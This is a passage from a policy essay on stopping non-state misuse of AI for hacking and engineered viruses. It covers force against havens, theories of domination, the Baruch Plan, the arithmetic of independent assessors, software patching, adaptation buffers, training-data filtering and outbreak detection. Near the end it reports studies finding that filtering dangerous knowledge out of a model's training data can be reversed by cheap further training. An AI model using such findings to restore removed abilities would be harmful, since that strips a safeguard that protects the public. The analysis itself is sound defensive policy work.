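Small actors more clearly lack the fear that might restrain a state. An apocalyptic cell wants the outcome that states fear, and a ransomware gang doesn't expect to suffer from its own attacks. Katzke and Futerman assume throughout that states are rational, and note in a footnote that misuse by non-state actors may be a separate reason for strong verification. Fear might still work on a host state that learned a group it sheltered was making a pandemic virus, and showing it the evidence in private could achieve more than a threat.

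### What a strike can reach

Bombs and raids destroy things in known places. What they leave behind depends on the kind of target.

| Target | What force can achieve | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre training a frontier model | Months or years of delay | Copies of the weights, and the researchers' knowledge |
| A small cluster running a downloaded model | Loss of a few replaceable chips | The model, which anyone can download again |
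| A virus laboratory | Capture of the people and samples, if a raid comes in time | Anything they have already moved or released |
| A training camp | An end to large-scale training there | Members who scatter |
| A hostile government | Its removal | A country that somebody has to police |

Software is the hardest thing to remove by force. Suppose ten copies of a stolen model exist, and a strike force knows where they all are and has a 90% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If there is another copy that nobody knows about, the chance of destroying every copy falls to zero. A 3-terabyte model can also be copied to another site in less than seven hours over a line that carries one gigabit a second, well within the 24 hours that the draft treaty gives a state to admit inspectors to a suspected site.

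Even controlling a country's whole network may not silence a group. When the Taliban cut Afghanistan's internet for about 48 hours in October 2025, the online propaganda of ISIL's Afghan branch seemed unaffected. The UN Security Council's monitors inferred that the group either publishes from abroad or uses commercial satellites.

The laboratory is therefore the strongest case for force, provided that somebody finds it before the virus is released. Finding it is hard. American analysts watched bin Laden's house for months, but on the eve of the raid their estimates of the chance that he was inside still ranged from about 40% to 95%. A raid is better than a bomb here because soldiers can check what they find, and an explosion might scatter the virus.

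Sabotage can sometimes reach hackers in a country that nobody would invade. In October 2021, according to American press reports, the United States and a foreign partner broke into the servers of the REvil gang and diverted its traffic. The gang went offline, but other gangs kept operating.

A large attack is out of the question against a host with nuclear weapons, and very dangerous against one with a nuclear-armed protector. Russia and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, but these do not rule out all force, since American commandos killed bin Laden in Pakistan without asking its permission. Six months after that raid, American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at the border, and Pakistan shut NATO's supply route to Afghanistan for seven months. A host can also be too useful to attack. In 2001 the United States wanted Pakistan's help to fight in Afghanistan, so it did not treat Pakistan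 as an enemy for having backed the Taliban.

Force is easiest to use against weak, isolated states, which well-organised groups tend to avoid. It is hardest to use against China and the United States, whose companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Under the draft treaty, those two states would be the first members of the council that reviews each use of force.

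## Keeping enforcement from becoming rule by the strongest

Even if the United States and China reviewed every strike on a haven fairly, Lomara, the invented country with three cybercrime investigators, would have no seat on their council and nowhere to appeal. It would be safe only as long as the two powers chose to behave well. Whether that matters if they do behave well depends on what is wrong with one state having power over another.

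### Power that nobody can check

Philip Pettit's answer starts with a slave who has a kind master. The master may never interfere, but only his own goodwill stops him, so the slave has to keep him happy. Pettit argues that the master dominates the slave, however gently he uses his power, because the slave cannot check it.

By the same standard, interference doesn't dominate people who control it. Suppose a government decides to build a prison in a neighbourhood. If the procedure was fair and the residents could challenge it, they can put the result down to bad luck rather than a hostile will. Pettit (2016) calls this the tough-luck test in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*.

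He takes a similar view of relations between peoples. Each people should be protected in making certain choices, its "sovereign liberties", that all peoples can exercise at once. These exclude choices that harm others, such as military interference or unilaterally adding to global dangers like antibiotic-resistant bacteria. So no host could claim a liberty to shelter people who are making a virus. Peoples are free in relation to each other when their representatives can talk straight, without having to adopt the "mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant".

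Pettit counts economic sanctions as possible interference, along with invasion and threats to shut a state out of important agreements. But he distinguishes constraints that outsiders impose from those that a state endorses, for example by joining a treaty. Washington's November rule on AI chips therefore fails his test in Malaysia's case, even if the rule is sensible, because Malaysia had no say in it. The same rule could pass under a treaty that Malaysia had joined and could use to challenge a bad decision.

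### Whether a bad government has a claim

Pettit's *A republican law of peoples* (2010) proposes that peoples with representative governments should secure non-domination among themselves and help less fortunate peoples to get such governments. States that oppress their people or cannot provide basic services have no claim of their own against domination, because protecting such a government could hurt the people living under it. Those people do have a claim, but their government can't make it for them.

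Lomara would probably keep its claim against outside control if its people control their government, because a country can run schools and hospitals without being able to trace a hacker. A collapsed state or Afghanistan under the Taliban would lose that claim. A stronger state could then take control of either without wronging it, if the people living there ended up less oppressed. Several of the most likely hosts would lose their claim, and a government that wanted to intervene would have a strong incentive to say that others had lost theirs too.

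Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, replies that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, even under a dictator. People who can't vote their government out can still, in principle, overthrow it and make the state their own. She imagines a small dictatorship that a powerful neighbour dominates. Guerrillas topple the dictator and try to build a free country, but they can build only what the neighbour will tolerate. The neighbour's power therefore limited the people even while the dictator ruled.

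She also rejects the idea that outside domination could be justified by the oppression it ends. Somebody has to judge whether it will end any, and a powerful state that makes this judgement alone is already using the unchecked power it was supposed to justify, even if its cause is good. Domination is also a continuing relationship, not a single event like a raid, so a strong state can't dominate a weak one for a month to get one result. In practice, outside power often strengthens the local elites who oppress people.

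Gädeke's view would still allow interference in host states, provided it takes place within common institutions where every state is a full member and can contest decisions. A common body could authorise a raid on a laboratory in Kabul, but the United States could not appoint itself Afghanistan's supervisor. She also says that a poor state should be able to count on aid without depending on a donor's goodwill, and should have a say in how the aid works. The offer of investigators to Lomara would have to meet the same conditions on aid.

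For havens, Gädeke's argument seems stronger than Pettit's. The main danger is that a judgement about the host will be mistaken or self-serving, and Pettit's exception removes a state's protection on the basis of that judgement. The difficulty is that no common institution deals with havens yet, so on her view any state that acts against one now acts arbitrarily, whatever it finds. A government that discovered a virus laboratory tomorrow would probably act anyway.

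### Whether the check has to be a world state

Nobody can overrule the states most able to use force. Republican political theorists disagree about whether a world state would solve this problem or make it worse, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*.

Wood (2015), in *Republican International Relations*, argues that non-domination requires a world state because the alternatives fail. Making all states equally strong would mean breaking up large countries against their people's will. Giving small countries better defences would not stop rich ones from bullying them by withholding trade. In a voluntary league like the one Immanuel Kant proposed, members could leave when they liked and could not coerce each other, so the weak would depend on the strong as a slave depends on a kind master.

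Wood's world state would be federal and very small. It would command armed forces, protect its members' equal rights and guarantee them against extreme poverty. Members would run everything else and could contest its decisions in court and in public. He suggests starting with countries that already trust each other, such as the members of NATO, and expects their small neighbours to hurry to join. He is less sure about the superpowers, which would have the most to lose. He also admits that domination might increase for small states outside the union while it was growing, though he expects this to pass because they could join. States suspected of sheltering dangerous AI actors would be among the last to be admitted.

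The main argument against a world state is that nobody could restrain it. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 2024) recounts that its early advocates knew it might become a despotism and proposed many checks and balances, none of which seemed strong enough to rely on. Victims of a tyranny today can sometimes flee abroad, which would be impossible under a world state. An essay published by the World Government Research Network adds that such a state could not learn from freer rivals, and that constitutional limits on a federal government tend to give way under pressure. Wood's model is the early United States, and he concedes that the American states did not keep the autonomy they started with.

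Building a world state would also be hard. In the past, states formed when one group conquered the others or several united against an outsider. Deudney (2016) argues in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* that nuclear weapons have ruled out conquest, because it is now much easier to destroy a rival than to conquer one. Humanity also has no outside enemy to unite against. That leaves the mutual restraints he favours, which members would tighten step by step.

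His union would have no general enforcer. It would forbid anyone to keep nuclear weapons ready for use, and at least two authorities would have to agree before anyone used one. Members would write matching limits into their own constitutions, and leaders who broke the rules would face criminal trial in courts open to everyone. Members would monitor each other's sites and could withdraw from the union.

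These arrangements suit warheads better than havens. According to Deudney, all the world's bomb-grade uranium and plutonium would roughly fill a school gymnasium, and it gives off radiation that instruments can detect, whereas copies of an AI model take up almost no space and give off no radiation. He recognises that weapons might leak to cults or gangs, and thinks police forces and intelligence services would have to cooperate in response, which he warns erodes individual rights. The right to withdraw is also riskier with havens. A nuclear power that left the union would need time to rebuild its weapons, and others might notice, but a host that left could shelter a group the next day.

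### The Baruch Plan and the fear of an American peace

In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig objects that Deudney's union would in practice be a Pax Americana, a peace on American terms. Somebody would have to search every country for hidden weapons and deal with cheats, and he thinks only the United States has the means. Deudney has also co-written a proposal for using American power to spread liberal democracy. Russia and China would refuse to join a union like that, so its members would have to stay armed against them, leaving the world much as it is now.

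Craig takes his main evidence from 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. An American government report proposed handing over atomic materials, factories and knowledge in stages to a United Nations commission, which would inspect every country. Then Soviet atomic spying became public, and President Harry Truman no longer wanted to go through with the plan. He asked the financier Bernard Baruch to draw up a new version.

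The Baruch Plan, presented in June 1946, would have let the United States keep its bombs and its secrets until a full system of inspection was working. Any country found to have an atomic project would have faced immediate action by the UN Security Council, and no permanent member could have vetoed that action. The Soviet Union had such a project, and Joseph Stalin knew that Washington was aware of it. Accepting the plan would have exposed his country to Council action that he could not veto. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote at the end of the year.

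American leaders trusted the other side no more than Stalin did. Craig reports that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff considered even a "99% guarantee" against cheating inadequate. A state that gave up its bombs would be helpless against one that had secretly kept a few. Craig concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on such weapons would do, and that the great powers would have to agree on it by compromise. He accepts that it might become a tyranny and thinks it sensible to look for ways to prevent that. His solution leaves open his own question of who would be in charge. Craig recalls in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) that similar reasoning once led Bertrand Russell to argue for war on the Soviet Union.

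The great powers would give up much less to close havens than to disarm their nuclear weapons. They would keep their weapons and lose only the freedom to attack host states on their own judgement. A virus laboratory that inspectors missed could kill millions of people, but it would not let China dominate the United States. A 99% guarantee that havens are closed might therefore be enough, as long as one missed haven is unlikely to be fatal to a great power.

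The Baruch Plan's political fault would carry over more easily. Everybody knew its no-veto rule would be used first against the Soviet Union. If American officials drafted a rule against publishing dangerous models, the Chinese government would probably see it as aimed at China, because Chinese companies publish the strongest ones, even though the rule would bind Amazon too. Craig's question about staff also remains. An inspectorate that borrowed its experts, satellites and soldiers from the United States would be international mostly in name.

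### Why one accuser is not enough

Suppose that 100 states are under suspicion and 5 of them are havens. An assessment that catches 90% of the havens and wrongly flags 10% of the other states would flag, on average, 4.5 havens and 9.5 innocent states. About two-thirds of the flagged states would be innocent, because there were so many more innocent states to begin with.

Now suppose that two independent assessments must both flag a state. Together they would flag about 4 real havens (5 × 0.9 × 0.9) and about 1 innocent state (95 × 0.1 × 0.1). The total flagged falls from 14 to about 5, and about one real haven is missed.

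If two strong states each act on their own assessment, a host faces action whenever either of them flags it. They would miss almost no real havens, but they would also accuse about 18 innocent states. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine works this way when every government applies it for itself, and each additional government would add more false alarms.

| Who has to flag a state | Real havens flagged | Innocent states flagged | Real havens missed |
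|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Either of two | 4.95 | 18.05 | 0.05 |
| Both of two, working independently | 4.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both of two, sharing sources | 4.3 | 4.75 | 0.7 |

The last row assumes that the second assessor repeats half of the first one's false alarms and confirms 95% of its correct findings. Under those assumptions, more than half of the accused states are innocent. An agency that relies on another agency's informant adds little, as happened with the fabricated reports of Iraqi germ laboratories in 2003. Two assessors are independent only if they have different sources and different funders, and neither gains from the result. Strong states own most of the satellites and intercept most of the messages, so an international panel would need its own evidence from sources such as surprise tests, chip sales and DNA suppliers' records.

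A flag from either assessor could be enough to send a state a confidential notice and an offer of help, which do an innocent state little harm. On these figures, nearly every real haven would get a notice, along with about 18 innocent states. Penalties and force would require both assessors to agree.

### The checks and what they cost in time

The draft treaty on superintelligence lets a single member both judge a project and bomb it. The checks in the next table would divide that power. The delays shown there are guesses for permanent bodies with staff on call.

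| Check | How it would work | Delay before action |
|---|---|---|
| Rules made beforehand | All members, likely hosts included, agree what counts as a haven and what may follow | None, unless the rules don't cover the danger |
| Separate fact-finding | Two assessors with different sources work at the same time | About four weeks |
| Separate authorisation | Members with no stake in the case, chosen by lot, vote on a specific measure | About a week |
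| Separate action | A third group carries out the measure and nothing more | About three days |
| Time limits | Permission lapses after 30 days unless the voters renew it | None, though an operation may have to stop half done |
| Review | Judges examine every use of force within a month and publish their findings | None |
| Compensation | The acting states pay a deposit, which goes to the host if the accusation was wrong | About a day |
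| Equal application | Every member faces the same assessments and the same penalties | None for a weak host, but perhaps years for a strong one |

Rules made beforehand do most to satisfy Pettit's tough-luck test. If Lomara helped write them before anyone knew where the next attack would come from, its government could more easily accept an unfavourable decision as bad luck. The rules could also require notifying the host, giving it time to answer while the assessors worked.

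Separating fact-finding from the decision has an American precedent. In 1794, President Washington needed a judge's certificate before he could use the militia. Deudney's rule that more than one authority must agree to a nuclear launch has a similar purpose.

Time limits address Gädeke's point that domination is a relationship. A raid that must end within 30 days is an act of interference, but open-ended permission to use force can turn into supervision of the target state. The American law authorising force after the September 2001 attacks had no end date, and presidents were still relying on it two decades later.

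The deposit is there because strong states don't reliably pay afterwards. The United States never paid Nicaragua the reparations that the International Court of Justice said it owed in 1986. A deposit would also affect the decision to act. Let B be what closing a real haven is worth to the acting state, and D the deposit it loses if the host is innocent. After one assessment, the chance that a flagged host is a real haven is 4.5 out of 14, or 32%. Ignoring its other costs, the state gains by acting only if

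0.32B > 0.68D,

which means only if D is less than about half of B. After two independent assessments the chance is 81%, and the state gains unless D is more than about four times B. A deposit equal to B would therefore discourage action after one assessment and permit it after two. This could work for hacking gangs, but no government could deposit a sum equal to the value of preventing a pandemic.

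The delays in the table total five to six weeks. That is much quicker than the Security Council was with the Taliban and shorter than the usual lag before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. It is too slow for a virus laboratory, because the beginners in the laboratory trial had only eight weeks for the whole sequence, and the authorities would probably not hear of a real group on its first day.

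An emergency route would therefore be necessary. Three judges on permanent duty could authorise a raid on one named building within a day, to capture people and samples. The full assessments would follow, and the deposit would be larger. To decide that quickly, the judges would have to rely on a single assessment. If it were no more accurate than the one in the example, about two raids in three would hit innocent laboratories. Evidence about a single building may well be better than evidence about a whole state, but the risk of false alarms is a reason to allow only raids, in which soldiers can look before they destroy anything. A state that used the emergency route wrongly a second time could lose access to it for some years, which would make the route less likely to become the usual procedure.

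None of this can physically stop a strong state. Deudney's matching constitutions would partly make up for that. Each member's own law would forbid its forces to attack a host without a certificate from the common body, so an official who ordered an illegal strike could face trial at home. This protection would depend on the country's courts, and American courts have mostly avoided ruling on whether a president's use of force was lawful. The best reason for strong states to accept the limit is that their rivals would accept it too. For example, neither the United States nor China, which is much closer, could lawfully bomb a suspected haven in Myanmar without a certificate.

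### Three hosts

**An incapable host.** Lomara cannot analyse the machines that hackers rented to attack foreign hospitals. It accepts the notice and asks for investigators, so help could arrive within days without authorisation from the common body. The checks restrain Lomara's hostile neighbour, which might otherwise have acted on the wiped machines alone. The neighbour would need a second assessor's agreement and a certificate before it could act, and by then telephone records would have shown that the leak came from one deputy prosecutor. Hospitals might suffer further attacks in the meantime, which would be a real harm, though a smaller one than a war over a leak.

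The procedure works less well if Lomara's government has collapsed, because nobody can ask for help or answer a notice. The common body could authorise a police mission, but a 30-day limit, though suitable for a raid, is too short for rebuilding a police force. The mission to the Solomon Islands, which had consent, lasted 14 years. A one-year limit, renewable by a fresh vote each time, would be more practical, though a year is long enough for supervisors to become entrenched. Pettit and Gädeke would disagree about who could object to the mission. On Pettit's account, the collapsed state has no claim of its own. On Gädeke's, its people could still object through it, so the mission would have to give them a way to do so.

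Orsund, another invented country, is a rich democracy whose parliament has forbidden the police, on privacy grounds, to scan people's private use of AI. Under Bostrom's argument, Orsund would be equivalent to a state that shelters terrorists. If the agreed rules required scanning, Orsund would break them from the first day. But if they required results, the assessors would check whether Orsund acts on warnings and stops suspicious DNA orders. A country that passed the surprise tests by using search warrants and careful suppliers would not be a haven.

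If Orsund failed the tests, it could choose its own remedy and would have a year to show that it worked. After that, members could withhold chips or laboratory equipment until it passed. A certificate for force could cover a particular laboratory but never the privacy law itself. On Pettit's account, Orsund's elected parliament gives it a strong claim, but the sovereign liberties he describes don't include endangering other people, so Orsund could not treat the matter as purely its own affair.

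This is the slowest of the three cases, and a group could do a great deal of harm in a year. The procedure also assumes that some method short of watching everybody would work. If none did, the other members would have to either live with the risk or override a free parliament, even with a better procedure.

Suppose that a nuclear-armed state lets ransomware crews attack foreigners, as Russia does, and both assessors confirm it. Nobody will authorise force, and nobody should, given the harm a war would do. A great power would not join a body that could order an attack on it, as Stalin's reaction to the Baruch Plan showed, and small states have little reason to trust a body in which a great power can block everything. A possible compromise is to let a great power block force against itself, but not the publication of findings, trade penalties or orders to pay compensation. Its trading partners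 might still refuse to apply the penalties, and the case could drag on for years.

Equal application therefore fails when it comes to force. Hamilton saw the same problem in the old confederacies, which used force mostly against their weaker members. The members could reduce the unfairness by never using force on a weak host for conduct that they tolerate in a strong one. Sheltering hackers would then never justify a raid on Lomara, however many hospitals had complained. A laboratory about to release a pandemic virus might justify one, because a great power that found such a laboratory on its own territory would have good reason to raid it first.

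## Limiting the harm when a haven stays open

Some havens will stay open, perhaps because the host has nuclear weapons or because the group works in a flat that nobody has noticed. Other countries can then only try to make the group's attacks fail when they arrive.

In the illustrative calculation, a haven that drew a tenth of the world's dangerous actors brought successful attempts to 10.6 a year. If defences in the target countries stop a share d of these, the expected number falls to 10.6 × (1 − d).

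| Share of attacks that defences stop | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 65% |
| 99% | 0.11 | 10% |

The chance was 18% with no haven and no such defences. If defences stopped 99 attacks in 100, the world would be safer with both than with neither, and the worst-controlled state would no longer determine everyone's risk. Defences also work against groups at home and groups that no government has accused of anything. A government that expects most attacks to fail can more easily wait five or six weeks for independent assessors before it acts against the host.

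The calculation assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. That is roughly true of break-ins at separate companies, but much less true of a new virus, which can get past every country's defences for the same reason, such as the lack of a vaccine.

### Fixing software before attackers find the flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving about 50 organisations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than ten thousand serious ones in about a month. Finding flaws used to be the slow part, but now checking, reporting and fixing them takes longest. Companies with large engineering teams can keep up for a while. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, against about 25 normally, according to *AI Found 10,000 Flaws. Can You Patch Them?*

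Progress looks far worse in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and almost everyone uses. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

VulnCheck, a security company, calls this a staggering failure, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products. The large total also appears to consist of what Anthropic (2026) calls candidates, meaning every crash or suspected flaw the model produced, before anyone checked it. In October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates.

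There are, however, too few people to do the checking. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announces free scans for projects, which VulnCheck says leave more of the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed nine. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft tried doing the checking first, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. AI can also write fixes, but *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) reports on a study co-written by Hoodlet, a security researcher, which found that about half of them don't work.

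Even a good fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. That is how the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox so cheaply. The security firm Rapid7 found, according to the software company FOSSA, that the median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to the American government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5 in one year. An office that updates its computers once a month takes about 15 days on average to install a fix.

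### Letting defenders go first

Anthropic later widened access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In August it began letting business customers have their code scanned by a stronger model, Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that these customers see the results but can't use the model directly, which makes it harder to misuse. Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security.

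This arrangement gives one company a great deal of power, since it decides who counts as a defender. Lomara's health ministry has no right to a scan and nowhere to appeal if Anthropic, or the American government, refuses one. Its hospitals would depend on a foreign company's goodwill, which is domination in Pettit's sense even if the company is generous. An AI agreement could give every member a right to have its essential services scanned, whatever the other members thought of its government. That could include states suspected of sheltering hackers, since scanning their hospitals does nothing to help the hackers.

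### Using the delay

Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can watch the few companies that train the best models. But a government that wants to stop anyone from getting AI with a particular ability, such as helping a beginner make a virus, has to watch more and more people as AI with that ability gets cheaper to build.

Toner recommends treating the period before an AI ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which to prepare. Her examples of preparation include training the operators of essential services, building new defensive tools with the best models, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. She adds that she is no expert in hacking or biology and means these only as a sketch. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise urge governments to reduce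 the harm an ability would cause once it has spread, as well as trying to limit the spread.

With a buffer of three to seven months, a timetable might look like this:

| Time since a closed model first showed the ability | Hacking | Engineered viruses |
|---|---|---|
| First month | The developer warns governments and gives the makers of essential software access | DNA sellers test whether their checks catch what the model can design |
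| Months two and three | Operators install fixes and disconnect machines that nobody can update | Governments buy masks and tests |
| Months four to seven | Hospitals and power companies practise working without their computers | Health services rehearse tracing and isolating cases |
| Too slow for the buffer | Replacing old control equipment in power stations and waterworks | Developing vaccines and building factories for them |

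The measures in the last row have to start before any model shows the ability. Toner thought the buffer for helping novices make known viruses had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. The laboratory trial suggests that mid-2025 models didn't help much with lab work, so governments may have had more time than she feared, but they can't count on having as much again.

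Governments could lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and asking developers to delay open releases. Toner supports short delays but not permanent restriction. She also concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or if somebody finds a way to make already public models much better at hacking.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can also keep dangerous material out of its training data. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro after finding that the model's hacking skill came partly from security material in its general training data and partly from security exercises later in training. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary programming. It then tested the model by giving it the source code of programs with recently disclosed flaws, a short hint, and three attempts to make each program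 run an attacker's code.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering and 33.3% for the previous model, K3. The extra training therefore raised the score much more than the filtering lowered it. The filtering would also matter little to an attacker with several flaws to choose from. If the results for two flaws are independent, the released model would succeed with at least one 96% of the time (1 − 0.19²), compared with 99% for the unfiltered version.

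Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, welcomes the comparison as rare but notes that the test is Moonshot's own. He also reports that Moonshot defended the release on the grounds that closed models public for at least three months were still better at hacking, and that open models help people check old software for flaws.

Knowledge about biological weapons is easier to filter out of training data than knowledge about hacking, because much of hacking is ordinary programming. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after deleting documents that contained terms linked to biological weapons, about 8% of the total. The filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the forbidden subject, over ten times more than models whose developers had tried to suppress the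 knowledge after training. But they could still use dangerous information they were given, for instance through a search tool.

The protection is also cheap to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would now cost less than $100 for an attacker who has suitable text and knows how to train a model. In their own experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. The models became worse at predictions about viral proteins but stayed about as good with others. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability, at a cost of $47 to $79 in chip time for the largest model.

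Filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and fragments about medicine, which they used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the factor was only about 30. Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models lost more ability and that restoring it cost more. All these models are hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so restoring the ability in a filtered model of that size could cost much more.

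Five beginners in a rented laboratory might not know how to retrain a model to restore what filtering removed, but they wouldn't need to if one skilled person anywhere did it and posted the result. Filtering is still worth doing because it costs little and may add to the delay, but a government shouldn't count on it for long.

### Catching an outbreak early

Defence against engineered disease mostly means early detection, equipment that works against any virus, and fast vaccines. If infections double every three days, a monitoring system that detects an outbreak three weeks sooner catches it seven doublings earlier, when it is 128 times smaller. Health workers might then have 50 people to trace, for example, instead of an unmanageable 6,400.

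Whether they can then stop the virus depends on how easily it spreads. If each infected person infects R others on average, and masks, isolation and other measures prevent a share c of infections, the outbreak shrinks when

c > 1 − 1/R.

The measures have to prevent half of all infections if R = 2, two-thirds if R = 3, and nine in ten if R = 10. A well-prepared country might manage half or two-thirds for some months, but almost certainly not nine in ten.

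Stockpiled vaccine helps only against a disease that somebody expected. The United States keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, but that vaccine would be no use against a new virus. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. This was extraordinarily fast but far too late to prevent a pandemic. Toner recommends work on vaccines and drugs that cover many viruses at once. Masks work against any airborne virus, and governments can buy them now.

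### The sceptics' case

Many people doubt that the world is vulnerable in the way Bostrom suggests. In his Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom says almost nothing about the dangers of stronger government, and that nobody has produced a data series showing small groups becoming more destructive. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can't kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg, a catastrophic-risk researcher who had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and hadn't found one.

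The recent record of hacking gives Hanson some support. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's searches and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. But this shows little about how dangerous the flaws would have been if attackers had found them first. There is also now a rough trend in ability, since models got much better at AISI's network tests between April and December 2026. Hanson could fairly reply that these tests don't measure damage. But a lack of past damage is weak evidence about tools this new, and waiting for a clear trend in pandemics made by small groups would be a terrible way to settle the question.

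Hanson's other argument is stronger. He worries that fear of unlikely catastrophes will lead governments to take powers they then use badly. How much this matters depends on the measure. Constant surveillance of everyone would do great harm if Bostrom turned out to be wrong, but patched hospital computers and a stock of masks would still be useful. This is a good reason to spend money on defence before giving anyone new powers to intervene, and to put checks on those powers.

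Successful defences do not refute Bostrom's hypothesis, however. If a vaccine reaches everyone in time, that virus was not a civilisation-ending technology, but another technology still could be. A defence also has to work nearly everywhere and all the time, so inventing one is only the start.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* proposes resilience as the main answer to catastrophic risk and argues that drastic controls could make things much worse. The Institute's companion essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, says nuclear controls were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because bombs need enriched uranium. Model weights have no such bottleneck, so the objection to controlling them indefinitely seems right. But making a virus still requires DNA and laboratory equipment, and asking sellers to check their buyers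 is hardly drastic. Resilience also relies on learning from failures, which suits hacking, where failures are frequent and mostly small, but not pandemics, where the first failure could kill millions of people.

### What defence can and cannot stop

| Harm | What defence can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at well-run companies | Stop most, and restore systems from copies | A few expensive successes |
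| Attacks on old equipment in hospitals and waterworks | Isolate it, and practise working by hand | Serious local harm for years |
| Simultaneous attacks on power grids in many countries | Limit how far a failure spreads | A small chance of catastrophe |
| A known virus with a stockpiled vaccine | Contain it | Deaths before the vaccine arrives |
| A new, very contagious virus | Protect essential workers and gain time | Most of the danger |

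Defence is therefore, at least for countries that can afford it, a plausible substitute for closing a haven that shelters hackers. It is a poor substitute when people in the haven are making a new virus, and mainly reduces the number of deaths.

Poorer countries would get less protection from both dangers. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in July, British and American government testers judged K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if somebody directed it and gave it initial access. Many clinics, town councils and small banks have systems like that, often with old software and nobody to update it. K3's successor is much better at exploiting flaws. If rich countries harden their networks, gangs that want money will also have more reason to attack poor countries, as terrorists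 do in Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model.

Vaccines have reached poor countries late before. At the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement that aims to give the organisation rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests that participating manufacturers produce during a pandemic, to distribute according to need. The agreement was to open for signature only after members had agreed an annex on sharing virus samples and the benefits from them.

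The cheapest protections for these countries are those that cost nothing extra to share. When a maintainer fixes a flaw in open-source software, a clinic in Lomara can have the fix on the same day as a bank in London, if the update installs itself. But somebody has to pay for each extra mask or vaccine dose. Rich countries have a selfish reason to pay, because a virus that keeps spreading in Lomara can mutate and come back to them.
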